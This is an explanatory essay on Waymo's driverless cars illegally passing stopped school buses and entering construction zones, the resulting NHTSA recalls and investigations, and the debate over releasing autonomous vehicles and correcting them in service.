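According to a letter from NHTSA to Waymo, that incident began when one of the company's driverless cars in Atlanta came out of a side street beside a stopped school bus. The car passed in front of the bus, near children who were getting off, then turned left around it and drove away. Waymo had anticipated school buses, and its cars normally stopped for them.

Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software includes features to keep the car from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. These features had not caused the fault before August 2025, when Waymo released a version that predicted other road users' intentions in a new way. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way, so the car drove on.

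The first event that Waymo traced to the fault occurred on 22 September. Its engineers found the cause in October, and the company updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. A week later, Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, emailed Waymo to ask whether it had a fix and would file a recall (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo filed one on 10 December. It knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault and no collisions.

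The August release may not have caused every violation. Atlanta's schools had counted six since May, and any before the release must have had another cause.

By 20 November, the Austin school district had documented 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses. In one, a student was still in the road, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). Waymo declined the district's request to suspend service for about eight hours a day, when children were travelling, until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. In December, the district lent seven buses of different makes for tests with two Waymo cars, as School Transportation News reports in *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*, but more violations followed.

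The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal investigator, published preliminary findings about one of them in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo was travelling towards a school bus that had stopped on an undivided road with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop.

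The Waymo then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo. Nobody crashed. The car had stopped correctly and sent a sensible question, so this failure seems to have had a different cause from the one in the recall.

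In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. A recall query examines whether a recall has fixed a defect. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened the query because most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the update. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

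The fix may have helped even though most of the incidents NHTSA counted came after it. The faulty version was widely in use for about two months, and NHTSA opened its query almost a year after the update. Austin's count suggests some improvement. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports 19 incidents in the first three months of the school year and four more in the next two, for a total of 23 by late January. The winter holiday accounts for some of the slowdown. NHTSA has kept its total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post about the filing, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), so outsiders cannot compare the rates before and after the fix.

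Naming an event and writing a rule for it therefore did not make the cars safe around it. Another sensible rule took priority in the autumn, and a person gave a wrong answer in January. In ISO 21448's terms, the August update had moved a known and safe situation into the unknown hazardous area, and Waymo learned this from its cars on the road.

Waymo traced the fault behind the recall to predictions and a priority rule, so the recall does not show a failure of model-free reinforcement learning. Retraining a learned policy could have a similar effect, though, and the cause might be harder to find. Waymo's engineers could look for a feature that dealt with priority vehicles, whereas a single network may spread the same behaviour over millions of weights.

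### Driving into construction zones

Waymo had similar trouble with construction zones, another familiar hazard. A federal investigation that began in May 2024 had already covered its cars' entry into these zones (Asianet Newsable, *US regulator closes probe into Waymo vehicles*, 2025). In April 2026, its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix six times, five of them on the same day. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars handled closures. On 18 May, seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again.

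The company decided in June to recall 3,871 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software had failed to recognise the construction zones, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo returned to freeways on 25 June with updated software, less than five months before the California ban.

### Release with monitoring

One argument for releasing such cars and correcting them in service is that more people would be hurt if the cars stayed off the road until they could handle every surprise. This holds if Waymo's cars injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers do, as its record on city streets indicates. Another argument is that a company can correct its whole fleet with an update. Waymo updated more than 3,000 cars in 12 days, but there is no similar way to correct the other drivers who passed the bus in Austin.

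A crash in Santa Monica in January 2026 gives this argument some support. A child ran into the road from behind a double-parked car near her school, and a Waymo hit her, causing minor injuries. In a statement quoted by Blad, Waymo said the car had braked from about 27 kilometres an hour to under 10, and that according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 23. The comparison is Waymo's own and assumes the human driver would have approached at the same speed. A careful driver might have gone more slowly past double-parked cars outside a school. NHTSA is investigating whether the Waymo should have been more cautious there.

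The main objection to monitoring is that it only prevents failures from recurring, so the public is exposed to each one the first time it happens. Because every car runs the same software, a new failure can also happen several times before anyone responds, as it did on the freeways. Unlike passengers, who choose to ride in a driverless car, children at a bus stop have not agreed to help test one.

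Self-driving cars can cause fewer injuries than human drivers overall and still be worse at one task, so a good average does not show that they handle every task safely. Koopman roughly estimates in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that Waymo broke school-bus laws perhaps ten times as often as human drivers. Waymo claimed that its November update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Deciding between these claims would require the number of violations per school bus encountered, for Waymo and for human drivers in the same city.

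A company can limit the public's exposure to a known fault while working on a repair. Waymo did this on freeways but refused to suspend service during school hours in Austin. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman quotes the school district's police chief, who said that the company "did not agree with our risk assessment". The refusal is hard to defend, because the district had video of violations and Waymo could not yet show that its update worked. A suspension would have meant fewer rides, but it would have removed a known danger to children.

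A suspension cannot prevent a failure that nobody has seen yet. The case for release with monitoring is strong if failures are usually as mild when they first occur as the incidents behind the school-bus recall, which involved no collisions. A quick update afterwards is a much weaker defence against a failure that could kill many people the first time it occurs.
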